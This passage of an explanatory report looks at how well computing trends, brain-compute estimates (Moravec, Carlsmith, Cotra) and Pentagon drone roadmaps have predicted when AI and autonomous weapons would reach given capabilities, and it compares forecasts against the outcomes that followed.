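- Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on a broad multiple-choice exam. Progress shared by all developers was worth 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, a halving time of about seven months. But 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models came from computation, and one company's models could differ 40-fold in efficiency.
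- Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), trained models of different vintages on datasets of different vintages, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models 3.7-fold. Jointly, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, a halving time of 18 months. They expect some gains to appear only at larger scales.
- Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), guesses tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. This includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Ho is uneasy about the figure, because it implies a million-fold gain between two models released six years apart whose designs look rather similar.

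### The falling price of a benchmark score

Prices are easier to observe than training computation. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, a score of 75 per cent cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

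This figure combines at least three effects. Chips deliver more computation per dollar. Algorithms need less computation per answer, often because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Companies also change their profit margins, or sell at a loss to win customers. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

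Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They used only open models, which sell near cost because many companies can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left about a threefold improvement a year from algorithms, according to the passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If the same rate applied to Roodman and Bye's data, and chips gave 1.5-fold a year, pricing and everything else would account for the remaining factor of 2.9. The periods and tests differ, so this split is only an illustration. But a planner who read the 13-fold figure as algorithmic progress could overestimate that progress about fourfold each year.

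The price also concerns running a model, which matters more for a drone, whereas Ho and colleagues measured training.

### Forecasts made in advance

All of these studies measure past progress. The evidence on whether anyone can predict AI progress comes instead from forecasts written before the results were known.

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would match people at 32 tasks, and published the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In 2021 Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four AI tests, and reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of forecasting on other questions. The table lists some of these forecasts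 whose outcomes are known.

| Forecast | Made in | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker good enough to win the World Series | 2016 | about 2020 | 2019 |
| Folding laundry as well as a shop worker | 2016 | about 2022 | not achieved by then |
| Matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | about 2050 | 2025 |
| Score on competition mathematics, mid-2022 | 2021 | 13% | 50% |
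| Score on a broad academic exam, mid-2022 | 2021 | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the software, mid-2022 | 2021 | 70% | 67% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | 2030 (experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | 2025 |

Forecasters greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. Steinhardt's group made a four-year forecast of a score of about 50 per cent in 2025, and AI systems reached that score three years early. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a date for the Putnam contest that was about 25 years too late. But they expected a laundry-folding robot too early, and Steinhardt's forecasters slightly overestimated progress on altered images. These are only a few cases, but an autonomous weapon has to move through the physical world and recognise targets that an enemy has disguised, so the mathematics results may be a poor guide to the errors in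 forecasts about such weapons.

Extending a trend has not solved the problem either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said that models completed half-hour software tasks about 80 per cent of the time, and that the length of task they could complete at that rate was doubling every seven months. At that pace they would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. By December 2026 the best models often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Their success rate on those tasks may have been below 80 per cent, but progress had probably outpaced the trend within a year of the report's publication.

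Long-range forecasts can't be checked yet, but forecasters revise them by large amounts. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. Cotra's brain-based forecast originally had a median of about 2050. Epoch AI thinks this may be more than a decade too late because the forecast assumed slow progress in software. By comparison, twenty-year forecasts of transistor costs are typically off by less than four years.

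### Extending an algorithmic trend by twenty years

The table extends each estimate by twenty years:

| Estimate | Halving time | Gain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best guess | 3.6 months | $10^{20}$ |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end of 95% interval | 4.5 months | $10^{16}$ |
| Ho and colleagues, best estimate | 8.4 months | 400 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at large scale | 11 months | 3 million |
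| Ho and colleagues, slow end of 95% interval | 14.3 months | 110,000 |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 18 months | 8,000 |
| Whitfill's correction to Ho and colleagues | 6.3 years | 9 |

The upper rows are hard to believe. Training a large model in 2023 took about $10^{25}$ FLOP. At Ho and colleagues' best estimate of the rate of progress, training an equally capable model twenty years later would take $2.5 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, or 25 seconds on a chip running at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. At Patel and Han's rate, the same chip would need two weeks.

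The measured record for language models covers about ten years. In a twenty-year forecast based on that record, uncertainty about the trend counts twice as much as all future shocks under Farmer and Lafond's error formula. The formula also assumes that progress comes in many modest steps. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a single design change, the Transformer, supplied 72 per cent of the progress they could explain, measured in doublings. A forecast for 2046 then depends on whether somebody finds another change as large, and one such change in eleven years is not enough to estimate how often they occur.

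Training budgets would also have to keep growing, since the largest known gains appear only at large scale. The supply of good data would have to grow too. Patel and Han note that most of the datasets they tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can only filter a fixed archive so far. Data generated by other models may fill the gap, but Patel and Han did not test this.

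Even a reliable halving time would only help a planner estimate when an existing capability will need less computation, not when someone will first achieve a new one. If recognition software works in a data centre but needs 100 times more computation than a drone's onboard computer can provide, a threefold efficiency gain each year would close the gap in about four years, and progress at half that pace would close it in about eight. Better chips would shorten both times. These estimates assume that the software can shrink that far. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that models below some size will never be capable general-purpose agents, and that heavily distilled models are more brittle than their test scores imply.

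## How have military planners turned computing curves into dates for autonomous weapons?

Military planners extrapolated a computing trend and matched the projected dates with weapon programmes. In 2002 the Pentagon's planners matched a projected 1.8-terahertz processor with a naval combat drone due in 2016. Processors in 2016 ran about 450 times slower than that. In 2005 the planners forecast that a processor as fast as a human brain would cost about $10,000 by 2030. Depending on what counts as an operation, that forecast came true in 2017 or is still about ten years away.

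The 1.8 terahertz came from one laboratory program, and the human figure from a rough estimate of the brain's capacity.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, published *Strategic Computing*, a ten-year plan for machine intelligence. DARPA chose three applications. An autonomous land vehicle would drive itself across country on reconnaissance for the Army, a Pilot's Associate would advise an Air Force fighter pilot on threats, tactics and the state of the aircraft, and a third system would help the Navy manage battles. By 1993 DARPA had spent about $1 billion on the programme.

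DARPA's planners estimated what the vehicle would need by scaling up from laboratory experiments. Its vision system would have to run at 10,000 to 100,000 MIPS to recognise roads, obstacles and landmarks at up to 60 km/h, while the most powerful conventional computers of the day ran at 30 to 50 MIPS. The computer also had to weigh no more than about 230 kilograms and use less than a kilowatt. For route planning, the vehicle would need an expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by specialists. This system would have to apply 7,000 rules a second, while existing ones applied 50 to 100.

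Vision needed between 200 and 3,300 times the computing power available. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it would reach that level between 1995 and 2001. DARPA wanted demonstrations from 1985 and the finished capability within ten years, so it paid for new parallel computers instead of waiting.

Martin Marietta built the vehicle, an eight-wheeled box about the size of a delivery van. In May 1985 it followed a kilometre of road at 3 km/h. By 1987 it could reach about 20 km/h on a road, and a team from Hughes had it cross 600 metres of rough ground at 3 km/h. Its vision software still made errors when there were shadows or the light changed. DARPA stopped the demonstrations in the late 1980s.

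Later vehicles offer a check on the 1983 estimate. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon van steered itself for 98 per cent of a drive across the United States, using a 50-megahertz portable workstation that probably ran at less than 100 MIPS. But it only had to follow lanes, and people worked the pedals. In 2005 Stanford's robot car Stanley won DARPA's desert race, covering 212 kilometres in just under seven hours. Its six 1.6-gigahertz processors together ran at perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 MIPS, at the bottom of DARPA's range. The car averaged half the driving speed that DARPA had wanted. Its job was also easier in one respect, because the organisers supplied the route as a list of satellite-navigation points.

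DARPA's hardware estimate was therefore reasonable, but its date was too early, and processors explain only part of the delay. Eight ordinary PCs together could have supplied 10,000 MIPS by about 1999, yet no car got further than 12 kilometres in the first desert race in 2004. The cars that finished the race a year later had much the same computers, but better software and more testing.

The Pilot's Associate had a similar history. Early versions ran too slowly for use in flight, and Lockheed's team spent much of the second phase making the software faster. The programme ended in 1992 with the system working in a simulator. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) gives one reason for the failure: "the available processor technology proved insufficient".

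In their 2002 book on Strategic Computing, the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman argue that the program's main failure was poor integration. DARPA had expected advances in chips, computer designs and AI software to feed into one another and then into the applications, but they mostly did not. Researchers built impressive parallel machines, but the expert systems and vision software never became a common base for the application teams.

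The evidence fits Roland and Shiman's account better. Slow processors did hold back the Pilot's Associate, but if speed had been the only obstacle, the continuing growth in processor speed should have removed it within a few years. By 2005 a desktop computer was hundreds of times faster than those of the late 1980s, yet the planners still thought a machine that could replace a pilot was 20 to 25 years away. The planners' one-line verdict mattered because it made the remaining problem look like one the computer industry would solve on schedule.

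### The terahertz mine-hunter

In *UAV Roadmap 2002*, the Pentagon's planners plotted the clock speeds of Intel's processors from the 386 to the Pentium 4 on a logarithmic chart and extended the line at one doubling every 18 months. They had used the same method in 2001.

Their worked example was a drone that finds sea mines in the surf, where troops would land, from its own video. For this they wanted 1.8 terahertz. The fastest desktop processors at the end of 2002 ran at about 3 gigahertz, and 14 years of doubling gives

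$$3\ \text{GHz} \times 2^{14/1.5} \approx 1{,}900\ \text{GHz}$$

so the processor would be available in 2016. The Navy's combat drone, then called UCAV-N, was due to enter service in the same year. The planners concluded that real-time mine mapping was "a reasonable capability to expect" at about the time it arrived.

In 2016 the fastest ordinary processors ran at a little over 4 gigahertz, about 40 per cent faster than fourteen years earlier. The forecast had been a 600-fold increase, but heat stopped clock speeds from rising in the mid-2000s. The Navy also never fielded the drone.

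In 2001, the Office of the Secretary of Defense explained how planners had arrived at the requirement for a 1.8-terahertz processor. An Office of Naval Research system that picked out mines in video from a Predator drone took 48 hours on a 500-megahertz processor. The planners expected better software to cut this to an hour. Doing the work in real time, which they defined as one second, would then require a processor 3,600 times faster, so they multiplied 500 megahertz by 3,600 and got 1.8 terahertz.

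In this calculation, the planners assumed that better algorithms would cut the time from 48 hours to one. That 48-fold gain is worth more than eight years of hardware progress at 18 months per doubling. Without it, the same method would have put real-time mapping in about 2024. The planners also assumed that no further gain of this size would follow in the next 14 years. If programmers had found one, the requirement would have fallen to under 40 gigahertz and the date would have moved to about 2008.

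The definition of real time also affects the date. A ship approaching a beach could probably wait ten seconds for its map instead of one. That would have cut the requirement to 180 gigahertz and brought the date forward by five years.

Finally, the calculation assumes that one processor does all the work, but software can divide a picture among many processors. A single processor at 4 gigahertz would need about seven and a half minutes, or less if it did more in each cycle than the 2001 model. Nvidia's P100, a graphics chip from 2016, has 3,584 arithmetic units running at about 1.3 gigahertz, for a total of more than 4.6 trillion cycles per second. The comparison is loose because each unit is much simpler than a whole processor. Even so, a planner who had projected total throughput instead of clock speed would have had good reason to name 2016.

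### Dates that did not move with the curve

The planners' dates were less exact than they looked. They gave 2002 for mapping mines within 20 minutes and 2016 for mapping them within a second. That 1,200-fold increase in speed would take a little over 15 years at the growth rate they assumed, but the dates are 14 years apart. For detailed terrain maps of an area 150 nautical miles square, they allowed only 13 years for the same increase, from 2009 to 2022. They probably read the dates off a chart by eye, and they did plot each one in the middle of a five-year window.

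A change between the first two editions is harder to excuse. The planners postponed their forecast of a terahertz processor from 2013 to between 2015 and 2020, but kept all four dates for mine and terrain mapping. If processors had reached one terahertz in 2013, they would have reached 1.8 terahertz in 2014, not 2016, so the change removed an inconsistency. It also shows that the dates did not follow automatically from the curve.

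In 2001 the planners attached a warning to the 2016 date. They expected silicon to reach a physical limit between 2015 and 2020, when the smallest part of a transistor would shrink to 0.1 micron (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre), so real-time mine mapping might have to wait for another kind of computer. In 2002 they still described this limit in their chapter on processors but dropped the warning from the passage about mines.

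The planners had the wrong limit. Chipmakers were selling 90-nanometre chips, with features smaller than 0.1 micron, by 2004, but the 2005 planners repeated the limit and its date. The real obstacle was heat, which planners in 2001 and 2002 mentioned only as a drawback of stacking chips into cubes.

The dates for silicon's successors moved much further. In 2001 the planners expected optical processors on the market by 2005, biochemical ones between 2005 and 2015, molecular ones between 2015 and 2025, and quantum ones after that. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* put any of these probably at least two decades away, though it said a hybrid might come sooner. The expected arrival of optical processors had slipped by more than twenty years between the two forecasts, but the planners kept the same curve for computing power, which these processors were supposed to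 continue.

### Why faster processors meant more autonomy

Planners cared about onboard computing partly because radio links were slow. A drone can send all its images to people on the ground, or it can analyze them onboard and send only the results. In 2001 the planners called the choice between these designs the most fundamental technical decision they faced. The choice depended on whether processors or data links improved faster.

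They illustrated it with a drone searching for tanks under trees. Its sensor records 100 bands of colour, producing 1.6 billion bits per image. Sending one image over a slow link that carries 9,600 bits per second would take nearly two days. Sending the coordinates of a suspected tank would take a fraction of a second, so a drone that could find the tank itself would hardly need the link.

In 2002 and 2005 the planners described processors and data links as being "in a race" and expected processors to win eventually. By 2007 they had concluded from this that commanders deciding whether to use force would have to trust a drone's written report without seeing the video behind it, and that the rules of engagement would have to change to allow this.

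Because of the forecast, the 2005 roadmap also advised the Pentagon to rely on the commercial market for processors and to concentrate its own research spending on algorithms and radiation-resistant circuits. This plan depended on commercial chips improving in the way the roadmap had projected.

### The ten-step autonomy scale

To connect processors with what a drone could do, the planners used a scale of ten "autonomous control levels", which the Air Force Research Laboratory had developed in 2000. The dates below are the 2001 edition's goals for demonstrations.

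| Level | What the aircraft can do | Goal set in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fly under remote guidance | |
| 2 | Monitor its own condition in real time | |
| 3 | Adapt to failures and flight conditions | |
| 4 | Replan its route on board | |
| 5 | Coordinate with a group | |
| 6 | Replan tactics as a group | Air Force, 2007 |
| 7 | Pursue tactical goals as a group | Navy, 2008 |
| 8 | Share control across the group | Air Force, 2013 |
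| 9 | Pursue strategic goals as a group | |
| 10 | Operate as a fully autonomous swarm | |

The planners placed Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone that could already take off, fly a mission and land by itself, between levels 2 and 3. The Air Force therefore intended to climb more than five levels in twelve years. *UAV Roadmap 2002* showed the levels as a trend from 1955 to 2025 and said these advances depended on the commercial sector continuing to improve processors.

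If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, they would become 256 times faster in those twelve years. But the planners did not estimate how much computing any level required, so they had no basis for linking the 256-fold increase to five levels of autonomy. The levels are also only a ranking. Moving from level 2 to level 3 might take a few months of programming, while moving from level 7 to level 8 might take a new theory of cooperation, yet the chart shows both steps as the same height. A straight line through these points therefore cannot be used to predict when the next level will be reached.

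The scale also leaves out much of what makes a weapon autonomous, since no level refers to recognising a target or deciding to attack it. A swarm that shared out search areas without ever firing could score 10, while a simple missile that chose its own target after launch might score no more than 3.

The planners' dates for combat missions still relied on autonomy. They expected drones to take on electronic warfare first, then attacks on ground targets and finally air-to-air combat, and wrote that progress depended on increasing levels of autonomy because these missions require many decisions in a short time. In 2001 they had called the roadmap "descriptive, not prescriptive". A year later they listed 49 goals and gave ten of them a deadline and a responsible office. The top goal was a combat drone for attacking air defences and other targets, to be ready for assessment by the 2010 budget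 year.

The mine-hunting example changed in a similar way. In the 2002 version, the Navy could expect the processor for its drone. By 2005 the planners suggested that the Navy could make real-time mine mapping a requirement "if desired". A contractor would then have had to deliver it, whether or not processors improved as forecast.

### A $10,000 substitute for a pilot

In 2005 the planners replaced the chart of clock speeds with one in MIPS that included mainframes and supercomputers, and they set a more ambitious target. They reasoned that a machine replacing a pilot would need human speed, human memory and the responses a pilot learns from training. They put human capacity at 100 million MIPS and 100 terabytes of memory. They called these figures "generally agreed", although the speed comes from one roboticist's extrapolation from the retina and other estimates differ from it greatly.

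The Office of the Secretary of Defense gave several dates for when computers would match the human brain. In the chapter on processors, it wrote that supercomputers were within a factor of ten of human capacity and could match it by about 2015. A few pages later, it predicted that ordinary microprocessors would match the brain's speed around 2015 and that a PC's memory would match the brain's closer to 2030. In the table of future capabilities, it forecast human-equivalent speed and memory in a PC-sized computer fit for an aircraft between 2025 and 2030.

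The two statements about 2015 cannot come from the same curve. A good desktop processor in 2005 ran at about 10,000 MIPS, which was 10,000 times too slow. It needed 13.3 doublings in speed, which take twenty years at 18 months each, so the trend gives 2025. Processors would have had to double in speed every nine months to get there by 2015. A good desktop processor that year was still several hundred times too slow.

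If one FLOP counts as one instruction, supercomputers passed the human figure of 100 trillion instructions per second well before the forecast date of 2015. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 137 trillion FLOP per second in June 2005, about when the planners were finishing the roadmap, but nobody could use it to replace a pilot.

The price forecast needed only moderate progress. Cray's Red Storm, a supercomputer on the planners' chart, cost about $90 million and had a peak speed of roughly 40 trillion FLOP per second. At the same price per unit of speed, 100 trillion FLOP per second would have cost about $220 million. To reach $10,000 by 2030, the price had to fall 22,000-fold in 25 years, halving every 21 months.

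Whether this has happened depends on what the planners meant by an instruction:

| Hardware | On sale | Launch price | What is counted | Trillions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Titan V | December 2017 | $3,000 | 16-bit matrix operations | 110 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | January 2025 | $2,000 | 32-bit arithmetic operations | 105 |
| AMD EPYC 9965 | October 2024 | $14,800 | General instructions | about 1.7 |

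The prices cover only the processor or graphics card, not the rest of the computer. By the loosest count, the forecast came true about twelve years early, at less than a third of the predicted price. With 32-bit arithmetic, it came true five years early. The AMD processor costs about $9,200 in 2005 dollars, which matches the forecast, but it is nearly 60 times too slow. Its speed is an estimate that assumes three instructions per cycle on each of its 192 cores at 3 gigahertz. If its successors double in speed every two years at the same price, they will reach 100 million MIPS in about 2036.

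### Why a low-precision operation is not an instruction

An instruction tells a processor to do one step, such as adding two numbers, fetching a number from memory, comparing two values, or jumping to another part of the program depending on the result. MIPS counts all these steps, including those that do no arithmetic.

The matrix units in an AI chip only multiply grids of numbers and add up the results. A single instruction can start hundreds of these multiplications. Manufacturers count multiplications and additions separately, so each pair counts as two operations. They can also raise the count by using shorter numbers. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, and the circuit that multiplies two of them is tiny. Multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers by the schoolbook method takes 64 of these 4-bit multiplications, plus the additions.

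A thousand trillion 4-bit operations per second is therefore far less computing than a thousand trillion general instructions. But it may be just as useful for recognising a vehicle in an image, because neural networks consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, and many lose little accuracy when they use low-precision numbers. A general processor would spend many of its instructions moving data. The matrix units are of little use for a route planner that works through a list of rules one step at a time.

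The difference is largest for the computer that has to fit in an aircraft. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a hand-sized module for robots, went on sale in August 2025, at the start of the planners' 2025 to 2030 window. It uses up to 130 watts and has a peak of 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second, about 20 times the planners' figure for a human. That peak assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the module performs about 8 trillion operations per second, about a twelfth of the planners' figure.

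Memory is further behind the forecast of 100 terabytes. The module has 128 gigabytes, almost 800 times less, and the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes. Four or five large hard disks hold 100 terabytes at a modest price, but they deliver data much too slowly for a processor that needs all of it many times a second. The planners did not specify which kind of memory they meant, and whether this half of the forecast is true also depends on that.

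### The missing software

The 2005 planners knew that hardware was not enough. They wrote that nobody could say when software would amount to "thinking" or how many lines of code it would take, and that programs were generally worse than people at recognising patterns. They gave no date for solving these software problems. Their table's date for human-equivalent airborne computing is based only on speed and memory, and the table does not show their doubts about software.

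The planners expected training to be the easy part. They thought a combat drone's equivalent of the Navy's Top Gun school would be "a post-flight download in seconds". Engineers can copy a trained neural network to a thousand other aircraft very quickly, but they first have to train the original on examples of combat that may not exist. The planners allowed no time for that training.

Target recognition shows how uncertain the software dates were. In 2005 the planners expected drones to recognise large numbers of military vehicles automatically between 2005 and 2010. In 2007 the Department of Defense thought that visual recognition in natural conditions, including automatic target recognition, was at least a decade away. The earliest date had moved from 2005 to 2017, although the processor charts had not changed. The tasks may not be quite the same, since vehicles are easier to recognise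 in a desert than in a wood, but a drone that works only in good conditions would not replace a pilot.

### What happened to the curve

The 2007 planners used the same curve but drew weaker conclusions from it. They repeated that processor speed doubled every 18 months, or rose a hundredfold in ten years, although clock speeds had by then hardly risen for three years. They also reprinted the 2005 charts, including the one that compared computers with a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. Their ultimate goal was still to replace the operator with a machine that could think at least as fast. But in the passage on processors, they dropped the $10,000 price and the date, and described the size and cost of such a computer as challenges to overcome.

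They also paid more attention to what a faster chip would not provide. They described how programmers could split work among several processors. They called software the most costly component, at $200 for a line of the most critical code, and noted that over half of software was for quality assurance. The most important near-term problem, they said, was getting a vehicle to react properly to whatever was in front of it. A ground robot that could not tell a wall of grass from a wall of granite would either stop unnecessarily at the grass or crash into the granite.

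In the Department of Defense's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009), planners expected machines to progress from close human control to a high level of autonomous tactical behaviour over 25 years, although the technology chapter has no processor curve. They listed batteries, data compression, stealth, teamwork between aircraft and collision avoidance as key technologies for drones. They called their technology dates "projections at best" because progress depended on funding and on how well scientists understood the basic science.

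Military planners had also become warier of optimism from outside. They complained that some commanders based their expectations of unmanned systems on films, popular books or over-enthusiastic vendors, and then asked for capabilities beyond any current or projected technology. They did not mention the optimism of earlier roadmaps, which had promised a substitute for a fighter pilot at the price of a small car.

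The Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047*, published the same year, still argued from computing speed. It predicted that by 2047 machines would observe, decide and act within microseconds or nanoseconds. People would supervise the machines ("on the loop") instead of approving each step ("in the loop"). The plan added that political and military leaders would first have to settle the legal and ethical questions about letting machines make lethal decisions. The planners probably chose 2047 more because it is the Air Force's centenary than because of any trend in computing.

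The nanosecond figure dates from the time of the terahertz forecast. A 4-gigahertz processor completes four cycles in a nanosecond, too few to fetch a number from its main memory, let alone judge a target. A microsecond allows 4,000 cycles, enough for a simple automatic response. A video camera that takes 60 pictures a second delivers one about every 17,000 microseconds, so a drone that relies on it would spend most of its time waiting for the next picture.

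The Pentagon's 2011 roadmap also replaced the ten-step scale with four levels: a person operates the machine, the machine carries out delegated tasks, it works under supervision, or it is fully autonomous. These levels describe how people and machines divide the work, and a faster processor does not by itself move a drone from one level to the next. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy because they focused attention on the machine rather than on how people and machines work together. By 2017 the planners had organised the roadmap around interoperability, autonomy, secure networks and collaboration between people and machines, which, unlike computing power, have no doubling time.

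## Does matching the brain's computing power tell us when machines will match human skill?

Matching the brain's computing power does not by itself tell us when machines will match human skill. Graphics cards costing $2,000 to $3,000 reached the best-known estimate of the brain's speed between 2017 and 2025, about when the estimate's author had expected. In 2017, computers had been beating chess champions for twenty years, but no robot could fold laundry as well as a shop worker.

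### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The 100 million MIPS that Pentagon planners adopted in 2005 goes back to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina reports edges and movements in about a million small patches of an image, roughly ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each of these detections, so matching the retina takes

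$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second, or } 1{,}000 \text{ MIPS}$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up the estimate for the retina gives 100 million MIPS, or $10^{14}$ instructions per second. The planners' figure of 100 terabytes of memory matches one in the same article, where Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte.

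The weak step is scaling by size. By Moravec's own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would multiply the retina's 1,000 MIPS by only 1,000. The answer would then be a hundred times lower, and computers would reach it ten years sooner if their power doubles every 18 months. Moravec had used neurons in an earlier estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls getting 10 trillion operations per second and expecting a $10,000 computer to reach that by about 2020 or 2030. By 1998 he wanted ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, and still expected it in the 2020s. Computers had meanwhile begun to improve faster, doubling in performance every 12 months by his estimate.

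Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to some 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a whole brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a brain estimate ten times higher would have fit equally well if the fraction were one three-hundredth. The computing power needed for strong chess also fell. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament at grandmaster level on a mobile phone, examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

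Moravec gave separate dates for the hardware and for human-level skill. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, but in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robots with such computers would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. The Pentagon's planners adopted his figures for speed and memory, but their table of future capabilities left out the twenty-year gap between the two dates.

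### How many years the estimates span

Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* estimated that matching the brain would take $10^{16}$ calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much in the early 2020s. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts for the most thorough survey since then, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He gave most weight to estimates based on the brain's mechanisms. Signals cross the brain's synapses perhaps $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each crossing, the total is $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second.

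Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ floating-point operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, and put the chance of needing more than $10^{21}$ below 10 per cent. He gave less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina, since the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain and software may not reproduce everything it does.

The table turns these differences into years, counting an instruction as one FLOP. It uses two measured doubling times for the price-performance of graphics and AI chips.

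| Estimate | FLOP per second | Shift from Moravec's date, doubling every 1.7 years | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | $10^{13}$ | 6 years earlier | 8 years earlier |
| Moravec | $10^{14}$ | none | none |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | $10^{15}$ | 6 years later | 8 years later |
| Kurzweil | $10^{16}$ | 11 years later | 17 years later |
| Carlsmith, high end | $10^{17}$ | 17 years later | 25 years later |
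| Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | $10^{21}$ | 40 years later | 58 years later |

Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing power alone spans 23 to 33 years of hardware progress, while forecasts of transistor costs are typically off by less than four years. When a planner combines a brain estimate with a hardware forecast, the brain estimate therefore adds the larger error.

Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough for someone with the right software, not the minimum needed. A more efficient program might do the same work with far less, as with chess, so even a correct estimate would not give the earliest date at which machines could match human skill.

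### Hardware that came before the skill

Training AlexNet, the record-setting image classifier of 2012, took about $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. IBM's Blue Gene/L, which passed Moravec's figure in 2005, could have done that in about an hour at full speed. But in 2005 there was not yet a large enough collection of labelled photographs, or a team that believed a big neural network was worth the trouble.

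Moravec had anticipated part of this apparent refutation. He thought nobody would dedicate a supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars to imitating one person, so AI would have to wait until researchers could afford computers that fast themselves. AlexNet's developers used two graphics cards made for video games.

Moravec also blamed the slow progress in AI before 1990 on the computers researchers used. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because research groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Programs gained new skills once the power available to each one began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. At 10 MIPS, they could read printed text using rules written by people. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He later wrote, in a reply that Carlsmith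 quotes, "I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

The record since 2012 mostly supports him. Epoch AI notes that many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computation to run them. Computing power was necessary, and once developers had methods that could learn from more of it, ability grew along with computation. But that connection is little help in predicting which skill will come next or how much computation it will take.

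The Foresight Institute, a think tank for emerging technologies, has suggested that hardware as powerful as the brain might become cheap and plentiful before anyone discovers the right software. Once someone did, human-level skill could spread very quickly, since nobody would have to wait for faster machines. A planner who saw ample hardware but no such skill for ten years might dismiss the forecast shortly before machines reached that skill.

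### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec's and Carlsmith's figures are for running a finished system. Training one takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs $10^{10}$ FLOP to label a picture and took $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as much.

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, therefore asked when a developer could afford to *train* a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She released her *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020 with a warning that its estimates were "very much in flux". She used six comparisons with biology, or "anchors", to estimate the total computation that training would take with the algorithms of 2020:

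| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does by age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks lasting seconds to minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The tasks last from minutes to days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
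| Neural network, long horizon | The tasks last from days to decades | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of every nervous system since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the chance that all six are too low.

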